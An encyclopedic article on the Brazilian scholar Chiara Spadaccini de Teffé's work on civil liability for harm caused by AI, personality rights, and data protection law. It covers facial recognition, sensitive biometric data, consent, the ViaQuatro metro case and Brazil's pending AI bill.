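# Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé on AI liability and personality rights in Brazilian law

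## Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé and the Brazilian law behind the work

Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé is a Brazilian civil-law scholar in Rio de Janeiro who writes, mostly in Portuguese, about the harm digital technology does to people and who must compensate them. This duty to compensate is called civil liability and is distinct from criminal punishment. Teffé's writing covers liability for AI systems, data protection and personality rights, which protect a person's image, name, honour and privacy. Typical cases involve a company director who follows an AI system's bad advice, a street camera that recognises faces, or a person whose intimate photographs spread online.

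### Training and posts

Teffé's *Currículo Lattes* (2023), the standard CV of Brazilian academics, outlines the career up to June 2023. Teffé studied law at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) from 2009 to 2013, with a final thesis on collective non-financial harm to consumers, then earned a master's and a doctorate at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). The master's dissertation (2016) covered how to protect a person's image on the internet, from identifying the harm to compensating for it. Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes supervised it, with the internet-law specialist Carlos Affonso Souza as co-supervisor. Gustavo Tepedino supervised the doctorate (2022) on sensitive data, which are personal data, such as those on health, race, religion or biometrics, that Brazilian law protects more strongly.

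Between the two degrees, Teffé spent two years as a full-time researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) and taught civil law at UFRJ as a substitute professor. In 2019 Teffé began teaching at IBMEC, a private university. Since 2021 Teffé has coordinated research and publications for the postgraduate course in digital law that ITS Rio runs with UERJ. ITS Rio (2022) also lists Teffé in this role in its faculty list for 2023.

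Enfam's *O Judiciário e a Governança Digital* (2026), the programme of a course at Brazil's national school for judges in August and September 2026, lists Teffé as a professor at UFRJ, without stating a rank. The digital law course is still running, and UERJ (2026) advertised 40 places for a class due to start in August 2026. Teffé and Sérgio Branco coordinate the open-access books that collect the course's best student articles. According to ITS Rio's *Dialogues of the Graduate Program in Digital Law*, the series has reached its seventh volume.

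Nine of the fifteen journal articles in the 2023 CV have a co-author, so much of what might be called Teffé's view is a joint view. Much of the writing also surveys other scholars' views, so a text may describe a theory without endorsing it. For instance, in *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias* (2020), Teffé and Medon list half a dozen possible grounds for liability for harm caused by AI, phrase each as a question, and remark that there are "many questions and, for now, few answers".

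### Civil law read in the light of the Constitution

UERJ is the best-known home of the "civil-constitutional" school, and Tepedino and Moraes are two of its leading figures. The school took much of its method from the Italian jurist Pietro Perlingieri.

Civil-constitutional scholars argue that Brazil's 1988 Constitution, which makes human dignity a foundation of the republic, binds private parties such as landlords and websites as well as the state. They reject the older view that a civil code is a more or less complete system for dealings between private people, while a constitution mainly organises and restrains the state. In their view, a judge applying a rule of the Civil Code must choose the interpretation that best fits the Constitution, and can apply the Constitution directly where the Code has a gap.

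Moraes used this approach to redefine "moral damage", the Brazilian term for non-financial harm, as an injury to human dignity. She breaks dignity down into equality, physical and mental integrity, freedom and solidarity. Many courts had treated moral damage as pain or humiliation, but under her definition a victim who felt nothing, or never found out about the injury, can still have a claim.

Article 20 of the Civil Code shows how the method affects a rule. It lets a person stop others from using their image if the use damages their honour, good name or respectability, or if it has a commercial purpose. The exceptions are consent, the administration of justice and the maintenance of public order. Suppose a stranger posts a flattering photograph of a sunbather on a hobby page. The sunbather has no case under the literal wording, because the photograph doesn't damage their reputation or have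 a commercial purpose. Now suppose a newspaper prints a photograph of a minister meeting a lobbyist in secret. The minister could suppress it under the literal wording, because it damages their good name and neither the justice exception nor the public order exception clearly covers a newspaper.

Both results look wrong, and the Constitution corrects them. It protects a person's image separately from honour and private life, so the sunbather has a claim even without an insult. It also protects freedom of expression and information, so the judge has to weigh the minister's interest against the public's. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court took this approach in 2015, when it held that biographers do not need their subjects' consent, although articles 20 and 21 might seem to require it. Lazzarini (2025), in an undergraduate law thesis, argues that deepfakes call for another rereading of article 20,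 because software can now produce a person's likeness without anyone having photographed them.

The standard worry about this approach is legal certainty. "Dignity" is a broad word, so a judge who can look past the Code to the Constitution has wide discretion. Otavio Luiz Rodrigues Jr., a civil-law professor in São Paulo, is among the critics who defend the autonomy of private law against this way of reading it. Tepedino argues, in a passage that Teffé and Medon quote in a footnote, that detailed statutes cannot keep up with technology, so judges will have to rely on general clauses and principles anyway. He says that only the Constitution, which ranks above every other law, can then unify the sources of law, and he counts legal certainty among the benefits. He seems right that judges will need principles, but his claim about certainty is less convincing, since two judges can both start from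 dignity and reach different conclusions.

There is better evidence than the footnote that Teffé shares the method. She published a paper in 2015 on image rights "from a civil-constitutional perspective" and another in 2016, with Juliana Chediek, on applying the method to Brazilian cases. The abstract of the 2020 article puts constitutional norms first among the standards for judging who is liable. In 2016 Teffé took third prize in a competition that the Brazilian Institute of Civil Law held for the centenary of the country's first civil code. Editora Fórum, which published the winning papers, advertises them as the work of a new generation committed to a law "tied to the fulfilment of the human person".

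### Who pays, and what the victim has to prove

Brazilian law has two basic kinds of civil liability. Fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*) requires proof of intent, negligence or imprudence. Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) requires proof of harm and causation, but not of fault.

Fault is the starting point of the Civil Code. Under articles 186 and 927, anyone who unlawfully harms another through a deliberate or careless act must repair the damage. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to show an injury, a link between the injury and what the robot's operator did or failed to do, and some carelessness by the operator, such as a skipped brake inspection. Carelessness can be very hard to show when the machine learns from data, because the operator may have followed every instruction and nobody may be able to reconstruct why the robot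 turned left.

The sole paragraph of article 927 imposes strict liability where a statute provides for it, or where the activity that the defendant normally carries on creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. Lawyers call the second ground the risk clause. If running delivery robots counts as a risky activity, the pedestrian does not have to prove fault, so the brake inspection no longer matters.

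The Code doesn't list risky activities, so it is hard to decide whether a given activity counts. Anderson Schreiber, who co-edited a book on law and the media with Teffé, reads the clause narrowly in a passage that Teffé and Medon quote in another footnote. He takes it to cover high-risk activities, either because they involve inherently harmful things, such as explosives or radioactive material, or because their methods can do great damage, as with nuclear energy. It makes no difference whether the defendant is a business or made a profit.

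Others would go further. At a conference of CONPEDI, the national association of graduate law programmes, Leonardo Augusto de Oliveira argued that the clause reaches generative AI. Oliveira reasons that a language model's harmful outputs come with the activity at a measurable rate, and that whoever creates a measurable risk should bear it. But almost any large business produces some harm at a measurable rate, so if that were enough, strict liability would displace the fault rule. Schreiber's reading, by contrast, would leave many AI systems outside the clause, though probably not one that steers a heavy vehicle.

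The Consumer Code (Law 8.078 of 1990) is one of the statutes that impose strict liability directly. Under article 12, manufacturers and importers are liable for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect, given how the seller presents it, its foreseeable uses and risks, and when it went on the market. Poor instructions can also be a defect. Article 14 has a similar rule for services.

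Article 17 treats every victim of such an accident as a consumer, so the pedestrian counts as one despite never having bought the robot. The manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that it did not put the robot on the market, that the robot had no defect, or that the accident was entirely the fault of the victim or a third party. Shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer matters a great deal in practice because the manufacturer has the logs and the engineers.

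The reference to the time when the product went on the market has fed a long dispute over development risk, which is a danger that the most advanced science could not detect at that time. Manufacturers argue that nobody could legitimately expect safety against an unknowable danger. Opponents reply that article 12 lists the defences and does not include this one. The same dispute arises when an AI system behaves in ways its makers could not have predicted.

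### The rights that technology tends to injure

Liability law determines who must compensate a victim, but only for harm to an interest that the law protects. In Teffé's work, that interest is usually a personality right. Articles 11 to 21 of the Civil Code govern these rights. People cannot transfer or waive them, and their exercise can be limited only as the law allows. Someone whose right is threatened can ask a court to stop the conduct before any damage occurs, and can claim compensation afterwards. The remaining articles cover the body and medical treatment, the name, the image and published words, and private life.

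Eleven articles cannot cover everything that might happen to a person, and the civil-constitutional school does not read them as a closed list. Tepedino finds in the Constitution a general clause protecting the human person, so an interest can deserve protection even if the Code does not mention it. This helps anyone writing about technology, because the drafters of the 2002 Code had no occasion to think about face recognition or synthetic voices.

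Two later statutes fill part of the gap. The LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Law 13.709 of 2018), sets out when companies and public bodies may use personal data and what duties they have to the people concerned. The Marco Civil (Law 12.965 of 2014), Brazil's internet law, includes rules on platforms' liability for users' content.

The Civil Code may change soon. A commission of jurists spent eight months on a draft that would amend or repeal 897 articles and add 300 provisions, with a new book of 89 articles on digital civil law, according to Menna Barreto (2026) in *O Livro de Direito Digital na reforma do Código Civil*. In January 2026 the resulting bill, PL 4/2025, was still before a temporary committee of Brazil's Senate. The committee devoted one of its hearings to digital law and AI.

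### From images to algorithms

Teffé's interest in data came before the work on images and AI. The CV lists a talk on personal data in electronic contracts in 2010, when Teffé was an undergraduate, and one on harm to people on social networks a year later. The master's on images grew out of the interest in online harm. During the same period, Teffé wrote articles on the liability of platforms under the Marco Civil, followed from 2017 by several pieces on intimate images published without consent. At ITS Rio, Teffé also helped to write briefs for cases in the Supreme Federal Court.

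Teffé first wrote about AI liability in 2017, in an article for the legal news site JOTA titled "Who answers for the damage caused by AI?". A 2019 book chapter and the 2020 journal article, both written with Filipe Medon, narrowed the subject to company directors. These three pieces are nearly all the work specifically on AI liability in a CV that lists fifteen journal articles and thirty-four book chapters, so Teffé is not mainly a theorist of AI liability.

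Teffé has written far more about data protection. Congress passed the LGPD in 2018, and most of what Teffé published over the next five years is about it, including work on consent (with Tepedino), the legal grounds for using data (with Mario Viola), and children's data, followed by the doctorate and a 280-page book on sensitive data. Teffé also wrote about facial recognition, with Elora Fernandes in 2020 and with Eleonora Ceia in 2021. This topic connects data protection to the older subject, because a face is a person's image and, once software has measured it, also biometric data. Teffé has continued to work on children, and taught the 2026 class for the judges on the "ECA Digital", Brazil's new statute on protecting children online.

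## Liability when a company acts on an AI system's advice

In their 2020 article, Teffé and Medon give the example of a company that requires an algorithm to rank every possible business partner, on criteria set in advance, before anyone signs a contract. They think a manager who disagrees with a firm's bad ranking and does the deal anyway could be liable if harm follows.

The manager could also be liable for doing the opposite and signing on the strength of a good ranking, without looking any further, if the partner turned out to be insolvent. The authors think people who run a company can be liable for adopting a system's proposals uncritically, choosing a poor system or giving it poor data. They particularly emphasize the data, because employees usually supply it and a system that learns from past decisions can reproduce the prejudices behind them. Their example is hiring, where somebody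 has to decide what makes a "good" employee before software can measure it. They call hiding behind the apparent neutrality of the numbers "mathwashing", a term they take from the American legal scholar Elizabeth Joh.

So neither obeying the system nor using their own judgement is enough to protect a manager from liability. A court would have to look at how they reached the decision. A manager's mistake is easier to prove when they override the ranking, because they have broken a written company rule. If they accept a good ranking without checking it, they have followed the rule, and a claimant would have to show that a careful person would have checked. Unless courts allow for this difference, managers have a reason to defer to the system, which is the habit the article warns against. Teffé and Medon also ask whether a manager may hand a decision over entirely or may only use the machine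 as an adviser, and they leave that open.

### Routes to compensation

The injured party might be the company, a shareholder, an employee, a creditor or an outsider, and might prefer to sue the company or the AI system's maker rather than the manager. The article surveys several legal grounds for such claims, mostly by reporting other scholars' proposals.

One proposal is to apply the liability rule for animals to AI by analogy. Under article 936 of the Civil Code, the owner or keeper of an animal pays for the harm it does unless they prove that the victim was at fault or that force majeure caused it. Whoever is responsible for an AI system would likewise bear the risk of its unpredictability. Paulius Čerka, Jurgita Grigienė and Gintarė Sirbikytė, whom Teffé and Medon cite in a footnote, object that software follows an algorithmic process closer to human reasoning than to animal instinct.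 This objection doesn't seem strong. On the modern reading of article 936, the keeper is liable because the keeper has the use of the animal, and a company has the use of its ranking system however that system works. A bigger problem with the proposal is that the Code already has a general clause for risky activities, so judges have little need to extend a rule about animals to AI.

That clause, in article 927, raises the question of which uses of AI count as risky. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, in a passage that the paper quotes, call the clause the right solution in principle for the widespread use of AI. But they reject "indiscriminate" appeals to it and want judges to examine each activity, system and context. A driverless lorry would probably count as risky, while a program that ranks suppliers might not. Fernando Noronha, another civil-law scholar, would drop even the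 requirement of causation for the most dangerous activities, provided that the harm is a typical risk of the activity.

A victim could also rely on the Consumer Code and argue that the system was a defective product or service. A defect is hard to prove, though, when nobody can read how the system works. The American law professor David Vladeck would presume a defect from the harm itself, reasoning that a sound system would not have caused it. Tepedino and Silva accept that every supplier in the chain can be liable, but they still require proof of the other elements of the claim. The company in the example may have to base its own claim against the software maker on the contract, because Brazilian courts generally don't treat a business as a consumer when it buys a tool for its own operations, unless it is clearly the weaker party.

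Some authors favour a "deep pocket" rule, under which whoever profits from a dangerous activity and can best manage its risks acts as its guarantor, preferably through compulsory insurance. But the party best able to pay doesn't always control the system. A large bank that licenses a scoring tool from a ten-person start-up can pay for the harm it causes, but it is the start-up that knows how the tool works.

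Insurance would ease that mismatch. In her 2017 JOTA essay, Teffé described a European Parliament resolution from early that year that suggested compulsory insurance for robots, similar to car insurance. It would cover every potential source of liability in the chain, not only human error, and a guarantee fund could pay for harm that no policy covered. In the passage that the 2020 article quotes, Teffé reports this scheme without arguing for it. Insurers would need some record of losses to set a price, and Teffé and Medon note that little reliable data exist on the long-term effects of new technologies.

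### Dangers that nobody could have known

If the maker of the ranking system proves that no expert could have detected the danger when the system went on sale, the danger is a development risk. The article draws on the 2017 essay for the arguments about whether such a risk should excuse the supplier.

Those who would excuse the supplier appeal to what consumers can legitimately expect. They also argue that the supplier has not failed in any duty of care or safety, since no one could have known about the defect. Their opponents answer that the consumer, who knows less than the supplier about the risks and the state of the science, would have to bear the whole loss from using the product normally. Teffé and Medon do not choose between these positions.

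Scholars also use development risk for the opposite purpose, as a reason to make the supplier pay. The article quotes Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, who explores this use. Mulholland considers a case where an AI system causes harm through what it has learned on its own, its programmers could not have foreseen this at the start, and no human can explain the decision afterwards. The companies that develop or exploit the system would then pay on the basis of social solidarity, the principle that one unlucky person should not bear a loss that belongs to everyone. Mulholland adds that companies might stop investing in fully autonomous systems if they had to bear such risks.

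The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the harm looks weaker for a system that keeps learning than for a drug with a hidden side effect. The drug's maker may have had no reason to expect such harm, but a company that sells a learning system knows that the system will sometimes do things nobody planned, even if the company can't say which. The company can limit what the system may do, monitor it and insure against the remaining risk.

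### Harm without a defect

Suppose the ranking system keeps learning after the company installs it. Several firms from one poor region go bankrupt, and two years later the system gives every firm from that region a bad score. The code has no bug, and the designers wanted the system to learn from bankruptcies. If a sound firm from the region then loses a contract, did a defect cause the loss?

Juliana Campos, writing about Portuguese law, would distinguish harm that comes from a machine's autonomy from the ordinary case of a faulty product. She describes such harm with a pun, *não é defeito, é feitio*, which means roughly "it's not a flaw, it's just how it's made". Eduardo Magrani, Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola ask whether a decision that results from self-learning can count as a design defect, a term that normally covers mistakes in the plans or the choice of materials. Teffé and Medon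 quote all of them, along with the Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo, who wants new liability rules because third parties are sometimes best placed to prevent the harm cheaply.

The gap may be narrower than it appears, because the Consumer Code's test of legitimately expected safety does not require a broken part or a programming error. A court could decide that people may expect a learning system to stay within certain limits. But that would help only victims whom the Code protects, who may not include a rejected supplier.

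After this survey, the authors conclude that there seems to be no general solution for now. The answer depends on the people involved and their duties, and on the type of AI and how autonomous it is. That was a reasonable position in 2020, although it gives a company little idea in advance of what it will have to pay for. The authors also worry about excessive liability, and they end by saying that the law should prevent irresponsibility but "above all" allow innovation.

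Medon put the priorities differently two years later. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he opened a hearing on AI liability by saying that the Constitution makes full compensation of victims the main aim, to be combined with technological development. The joint article's emphasis on innovation may therefore not reflect what either author thinks separately.

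### What a director has to do

Teffé and Medon are much more definite about company directors. Article 1,011 of the Civil Code requires directors to take the same care that an active and upright person takes with their own business, and article 153 of the Corporations Law (Law 6.404 of 1976) has a similar rule. Directors are not personally liable for ordinary acts of management, which count as acts of the company, but they are liable if they act with fault or intent or break the law or the company's bylaws.

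Ana Frazão, a company-law scholar on whom the article relies heavily, argues that a decision delegated to software remains the director's, because the director adopted it. In her view, a company that uses an algorithm without knowing how it acts has made an uninformed decision and breached the duty of diligence, as has a company that fails to monitor the results. She gives the example of pricing software that ends up colluding with competitors' software, for which both the company and its managers might be liable.

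The article compares AI with a human expert. Directors may take specialist advice and rely on other people within limits, and they may use AI in the same way if they make sure it is qualified for the task. They must also take care over its training and when deciding whether to accept its proposals, especially if the decision could determine the company's future.

It is less clear what "knowing how it acts" means for a system that its own makers cannot fully explain. Teffé and Medon seem to mean, more practically, that directors should know a system's limitations and what it really takes into account. A literal requirement would keep many learning systems out of the boardroom. Teffé and Medon also urge directors to demand more algorithmic transparency while respecting business secrets.

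The authors treat the duty of diligence as a duty of means, which governs how a director makes a decision and does not guarantee a good result. A director who chose the ranking system carefully and monitored it is therefore not liable merely because it recommended a partner that went bankrupt. The authors argue that directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would become too cautious, and that few people would want the job.

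At the 2022 hearing, Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a professor at UERJ, gave the closely parallel example of a doctor who follows an app's recommendation and harms a patient. The doctor cannot escape liability by blaming the app, because the doctor chose the treatment and should have consulted other sources too. But the Consumer Code generally makes doctors, like other independent professionals, liable only for fault. Guedes favored strict liability if a single rule had to cover all makers and suppliers of AI, but thought no single rule could cover everyone who uses it.

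### Victims who cannot see inside the system

A duty of means protects careful directors, but it could leave victims without compensation. If ranking suppliers is not a risky activity and the Consumer Code does not apply, the sound firm that lost a contract because of its region has to prove fault. It then faces the same difficulty as the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot.

Teffé and Medon partly answer this, because their rule about directors does not protect the company from liability. They say a company has a duty to organise itself properly and can be liable if it lacks the controls to keep its activities lawful and manage its risks. The firm could sue on that basis, but it would still need evidence of something the company failed to do.

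At the 2022 hearing, Mulholland objected to Bill 21/2020, an earlier AI bill that would have made fault the normal basis of liability. Mulholland argued that this would burden victims too heavily, since they would have to identify careless conduct by a developer whose system might be opaque. Mulholland preferred the risk clause and also considered compulsory insurance a suitable remedy. On this view, the rejected firm would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to link its loss to the system. Tepedino and Silva's approach is less generous to the firm, which would first have to persuade a judge that this particular use of AI was risky.

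Other speakers at the hearing also opposed the bill's preference for fault-based liability. Anderson Schreiber said that if Brazilian law favoured either regime, it would be strict liability, and that AI would fall under it. This is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading of the risk clause that Teffé and Medon quote from one of his earlier books. Schreiber did warn against a single regime for every use of AI, which he compared to a single liability rule for every medical technique. Nelson Rosenvald argued that the risk clause can apply to activities that are not dangerous, and gave discrimination by an AI system as an example of an inherent risk. He also wanted the law to reward companies that take exceptional care, even under strict liability.

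Divino (2024), in *Inteligência artificial, danos e responsabilidade*, argues that fault suits AI better than strict liability, because learning systems involve uncertainty and there are too few studies and data to establish how risky they are. Divino would also allow ethical safeguards in a system's programming to break the chain of causation, and so excuse the developer. The point about evidence has some merit, since a clause for activities that are risky "by nature" requires some reason to think they are. But missing data hurt the victim at least as much as the company, and the company is better placed to collect them. It would be fairer to keep fault as the test and make the company prove that it was careful.

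### The AI bill

Brazil's AI bill originally took this middle course for systems outside its high-risk category. The bill was based on a draft by the Senate's commission of jurists, which held the 2022 hearing and included Medon and Frazão. In *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) proposed that suppliers and operators of AI systems repair in full any harm they cause, however autonomous the system. An operator is anyone who uses a system in their own name or for their own benefit, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The company in the example would count as an operator. Its director uses the system on the company's behalf, so company law would probably still govern the director's own liability.

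Under the 2023 text, suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems would have been strictly liable, to the extent of their part in the harm. For other systems, the law would have presumed their fault unless they disproved it. The high-risk list included software for hiring, medical diagnosis and rating the creditworthiness of individuals, but not software for ranking companies. The rejected firm could therefore have relied on presumed fault, while a job applicant harmed by the same company's software could have relied on strict liability.

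Suppliers would make the first assessment of a system's risk, and a public authority could correct it. Suppliers would have a reason to understate the risk, since the category affects what they might have to pay. Their defences would include proof that the victim or a third party was solely responsible, or that an outside event caused the harm, but not development risk. The Consumer Code would continue to apply to consumers.

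Pacheco also addressed the two dangers in the ranking example, though only for high-risk systems. Human supervisors would have to be able to recognise when they are tempted to trust a system too much, and be able to ignore or reverse its results. As an example of what can happen otherwise, Divino describes the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost its engines off Norway in March 2019 after its control system detected low oil and shut them down. The captain could not restart them because the software's designers had allowed humans only to observe.

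The version the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 dropped the two levels and left liability to the Civil Code and the Consumer Code. To decide which regime applies, a judge would consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, the nature of the parties, and whether existing law has a regime for them. The judge would reverse the burden of proof if the victim was in a weak position to prove the claim, or if the way the system works made proof excessively difficult.

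Teffé and Medon wrote three years before the bill, so their article doesn't assess either version. But the Senate's text is closer to their case-by-case answer, because liability under it depends on the parties and the system's autonomy. The 2023 text was better for the rejected firm, which would have started with a presumption in its favour. Under the Senate's version, the firm would have to ask a judge to reverse the burden of proof, and might not know which liability regime applied until the case was under way. Reversing the burden answers much of Mulholland's concern about opacity, but only for victims who can afford to sue before these questions are settled.

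The Chamber of Deputies has been slow to act on the bill. In June, Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote. Motta said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, which must consider the bill again if the Chamber amends it. By mid-July the vote had been put off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported in August that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still working on the subject during the election campaign. On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according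 to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

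## Facial recognition, sensitive data and automated decisions

Brazilian public bodies have used facial recognition since at least 2011, with a surge in 2018 and 2019 that included projects in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, according to *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025) reports on a study by Brazil's federal public defenders and CESeC, a research centre at Candido Mendes University in Rio. According to the study, the technology spread after Brazil hosted the 2014 World Cup, partly on the promise of making criminals easier to identify. Security agencies are the main users, and most of the people they film and classify don't know about it.

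Brasil de Fato, a news site, reports that police at Bonsucesso station in Rio went straight up to a man named Natan. They eventually showed him a photograph of someone with a head wound, apparently taken inside a police station. After a tense exchange, they accepted that he wasn't the man they wanted. When asked why they had picked him out, they pointed to a camera on the other side of the station.

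Even an accurate system will wrongly flag many innocent people if it scans a crowd. Suppose it checks 100,000 passengers a day against a list of wanted people and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, or about 100 a day. If five wanted people also pass through and the system catches them all, about 95% of the people it flags are innocent. In *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a guide for lawyers, Moreira (2022) calls police facial recognition inefficient and prone to error. Moreira wrote it for a campaign that wants a complete ban on police use.

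Teffé's CV lists three co-authored works on facial recognition. Two are from 2020, with Elora Fernandes: a book chapter on "protection and limits" when the technology uses sensitive data, and a short article for the legal news site Migalhas, whose title is a question about whether to leave the technology alone, regulate it or ban it. The third, with Eleonora Ceia in 2021, is a critical analysis of facial recognition and public security in the city of Rio, focusing on fundamental rights and the division of powers in Brazil's federation. That division matters because the states run most of the police and can buy cameras, but they have limited power to regulate their use, since criminal procedure and, since 2022, data protection are matters for federal legislation.

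Teffé's doctoral thesis and an article with Mario Viola partly answer the question in the Migalhas title by showing which private uses of a person's face Teffé does and doesn't accept.

### When a face becomes sensitive data

Camera footage of a passenger in a metro station is personal data if someone could identify her from it, because the LGPD covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. The footage is not yet biometric data, so it is not sensitive on that ground.

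The LGPD lists biometric data as sensitive but doesn't define the term. Teffé (2022), in *Dados pessoais sensíveis*, therefore looks to legal scholarship and foreign law, and cites guidance from the British data protection regulator. Under that guidance, a digital photograph becomes biometric data only through "specific technical processing", which usually means that software turns the image into a template, a digital profile of the individual, for automatic matching. Using the photograph to identify someone is not enough by itself. The passenger's image therefore becomes biometric data when software measures her face, whether or not it finds a match.

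Teffé argues that the more sensitive information is, the more it exposes a person to undue interference with their freedom and to unlawful or abusive discrimination. The special category of sensitive data is therefore based on two principles, the free development of personality and non-discrimination. Teffé also uses the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà's idea of an "electronic body", which extends the protection of a person's physical body to the data about them.

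Biometric data differ from other sensitive data, such as those on religion or politics, because people don't generally choose them. In Teffé's phrase, "the body becomes the password". People can't replace their face as they would a stolen password, so a leak can do lasting damage. The thesis discusses whether some data should count as "highly sensitive", for instance because the people concerned are especially vulnerable. Teffé's book of the same year, based on the thesis, also covers practical safeguards, such as when to prepare a report on the likely impact of using the data.

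Teffé and Viola (2020), in *Tratamento de dados pessoais na LGPD*, argue that whether data are sensitive depends not only on the statutory list but also on the context, on what other information they can be combined with, and on whether their use could stigmatise someone. A year of pharmacy receipts, for example, may reveal an illness even though a single receipt doesn't look sensitive. The LGPD partly adopts this approach, since article 11 also protects data that reveal sensitive information and could harm the person. However, a company may not know which rules apply until it has worked out what its data could reveal.

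### Which uses the law allows

The LGPD requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, meaning one of the justifications listed in article 7 for ordinary data or article 11 for sensitive data. Teffé and Viola consider both lists exhaustive, although some of the items are broad.

The move from article 7 to article 11 matters a great deal for the passenger's face. Under article 7, a company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interest" without asking anyone, if the use is proportionate and people could reasonably expect it. Article 11 has no such basis, and also leaves out the protection of credit. It allows the use of sensitive data with consent or, without consent, where this is indispensable for one of seven purposes:

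- meeting a legal or regulatory obligation
- carrying out public policies laid down in laws or regulations
- research by a research body
- exercising rights, including under a contract or in legal proceedings
- protecting someone's life or physical safety
- health care by professionals, health services or health authorities
- preventing fraud and protecting the person when an electronic system identifies or authenticates them

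The last purpose covers many everyday uses of biometrics. Teffé and Viola think a bank may check a customer's biometric data at a cash machine without prior consent, and an employer may do the same at the door of a restricted area. A hospital may ask for a patient's thumbprint to make sure nobody else is using their health insurance. But this basis does not apply if the person's fundamental rights and freedoms outweigh it.

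These examples all involve checking whether a person is who they claim to be. When a shop scans everyone who walks in to look for known shoplifters, the fraud basis probably doesn't cover most customers, because they haven't claimed an identity or tried to log in to anything. The shop can't rely on legitimate interest either, so it would need consent or a convincing argument under one of the other legal bases.

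Teffé and Viola treat all the grounds for processing in article 11 as equal, and quote Caitlin Mulholland in support. Some scholars think the article gives consent priority, because it lists consent first and allows the other grounds only where the processing is "indispensable". Teffé and Viola add that consent can be the wrong choice when another basis fits, and that people can withdraw it, so companies will often be better off with an alternative. Of the three options in the Migalhas title, this account fits regulation, at least for private companies.

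### Consent from people who cannot refuse

The LGPD requires consent to be free, informed, unambiguous and given for a particular purpose. For sensitive data, it must also be specific and highlighted. Teffé and Viola explain what each requirement involves and refer readers to an earlier chapter by Teffé and Gustavo Tepedino.

Consent is free if the person can really accept or refuse, which depends partly on their bargaining power. It is informed if they know, among other things, who will use the data, for what purpose, for how long and who else will receive them. It is unambiguous if the person takes a positive act such as ticking an empty box, so walking past a sign under a camera isn't enough. It is specific if it is tied to definite purposes, and highlighted if the request stands out from the rest of the document. The company has to prove that it met these conditions, and it can't later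 apply the consent to a new purpose.

Teffé and Viola are less demanding about take-it-or-leave-it terms. Article 9 requires a company that makes the use of data a condition of its service to tell people so prominently. Teffé and Viola say this regulates the "all or nothing" approach and encourages more detailed privacy choices, but a clear warning doesn't help someone who needs the service.

Teffé addresses this problem in the thesis through a case about the São Paulo metro. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the company that runs the Yellow Line, installed "interactive doors" that filmed passengers as they looked at advertisements. The system estimated their sex, age group and emotional reaction so that ViaQuatro could sell advertising more effectively. The consumer institute Idec and other organisations sued, asking the court to end the practice unless passengers consented and to award at least R$100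 million in compensation.

On 7 May 2021 the judge found that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' image rights, the rules on sensitive data and consumer law. The judge took into account that children also used the station. ViaQuatro had to stop collecting the data without passengers' prior consent and pay R$100,000 in collective moral damages into a public fund. In 2023 São Paulo's Court of Justice upheld the ruling and raised the award to R$500,000.

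Teffé says the judge dealt with the problem precisely, but questions whether consent could ever justify the cameras. Many passengers depend on the metro because it is cheap and they have no other way to travel, so they can't really refuse consent. Teffé also finds the purpose hard to defend, since it was purely commercial and served no significant public interest.

Teffé's position is stricter than the judge's, and more convincing. The ruling lets ViaQuatro bring the cameras back if it obtains consent, but a camera pointed at a platform films everyone, including people who have refused. Consent might be freely given if volunteers watched advertisements in a separate booth in exchange for a discount, but this would be a very different project from the one ViaQuatro launched.

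It is harder to say whether the doors used biometric data. A system that guesses a passenger's mood and then discards the image may never create a template that identifies her, so it might not meet the British regulator's test for biometric data. Teffé explains that emotion recognition works in three steps, none of which requires a name: the software finds a face, detects its expression and assigns that expression to an emotion. Teffé's contextual approach suits this case better, because inferences about someone's emotions can be intrusive even if the company never learns who they are. The thesis lists other uses of the technology, including choosing job candidates and monitoring pupils' attention and employees' moods, where refusing could be just as difficult.

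In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Tools for Humanity, which was offering cryptocurrency for iris scans, to stop paying for them. The authority reasoned that the money could interfere with free consent, especially among people in financial need. In the metro case, by contrast, the problem was that passengers had too few alternatives. In June the authority began a public consultation on biometric data to prepare possible rules.

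### What the police exception leaves out

The man stopped at Bonsucesso could make little use of these protections, because article 4 excludes from the LGPD any data processing exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation of crimes. The police therefore don't need a legal basis under article 11, and a person they stop has no right under the LGPD to see the match, correct it or ask for a review.

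Teffé and Viola point out that the exclusion is conditional. A separate law must govern this processing, limit it to proportionate and strictly necessary measures, and respect due process, the general principles of data protection and people's rights under the LGPD. Private companies may handle such data only under the supervision of a public body, and they may not process a whole police database unless the state owns all their capital. The data protection authority must also request impact reports from those responsible for the processing.

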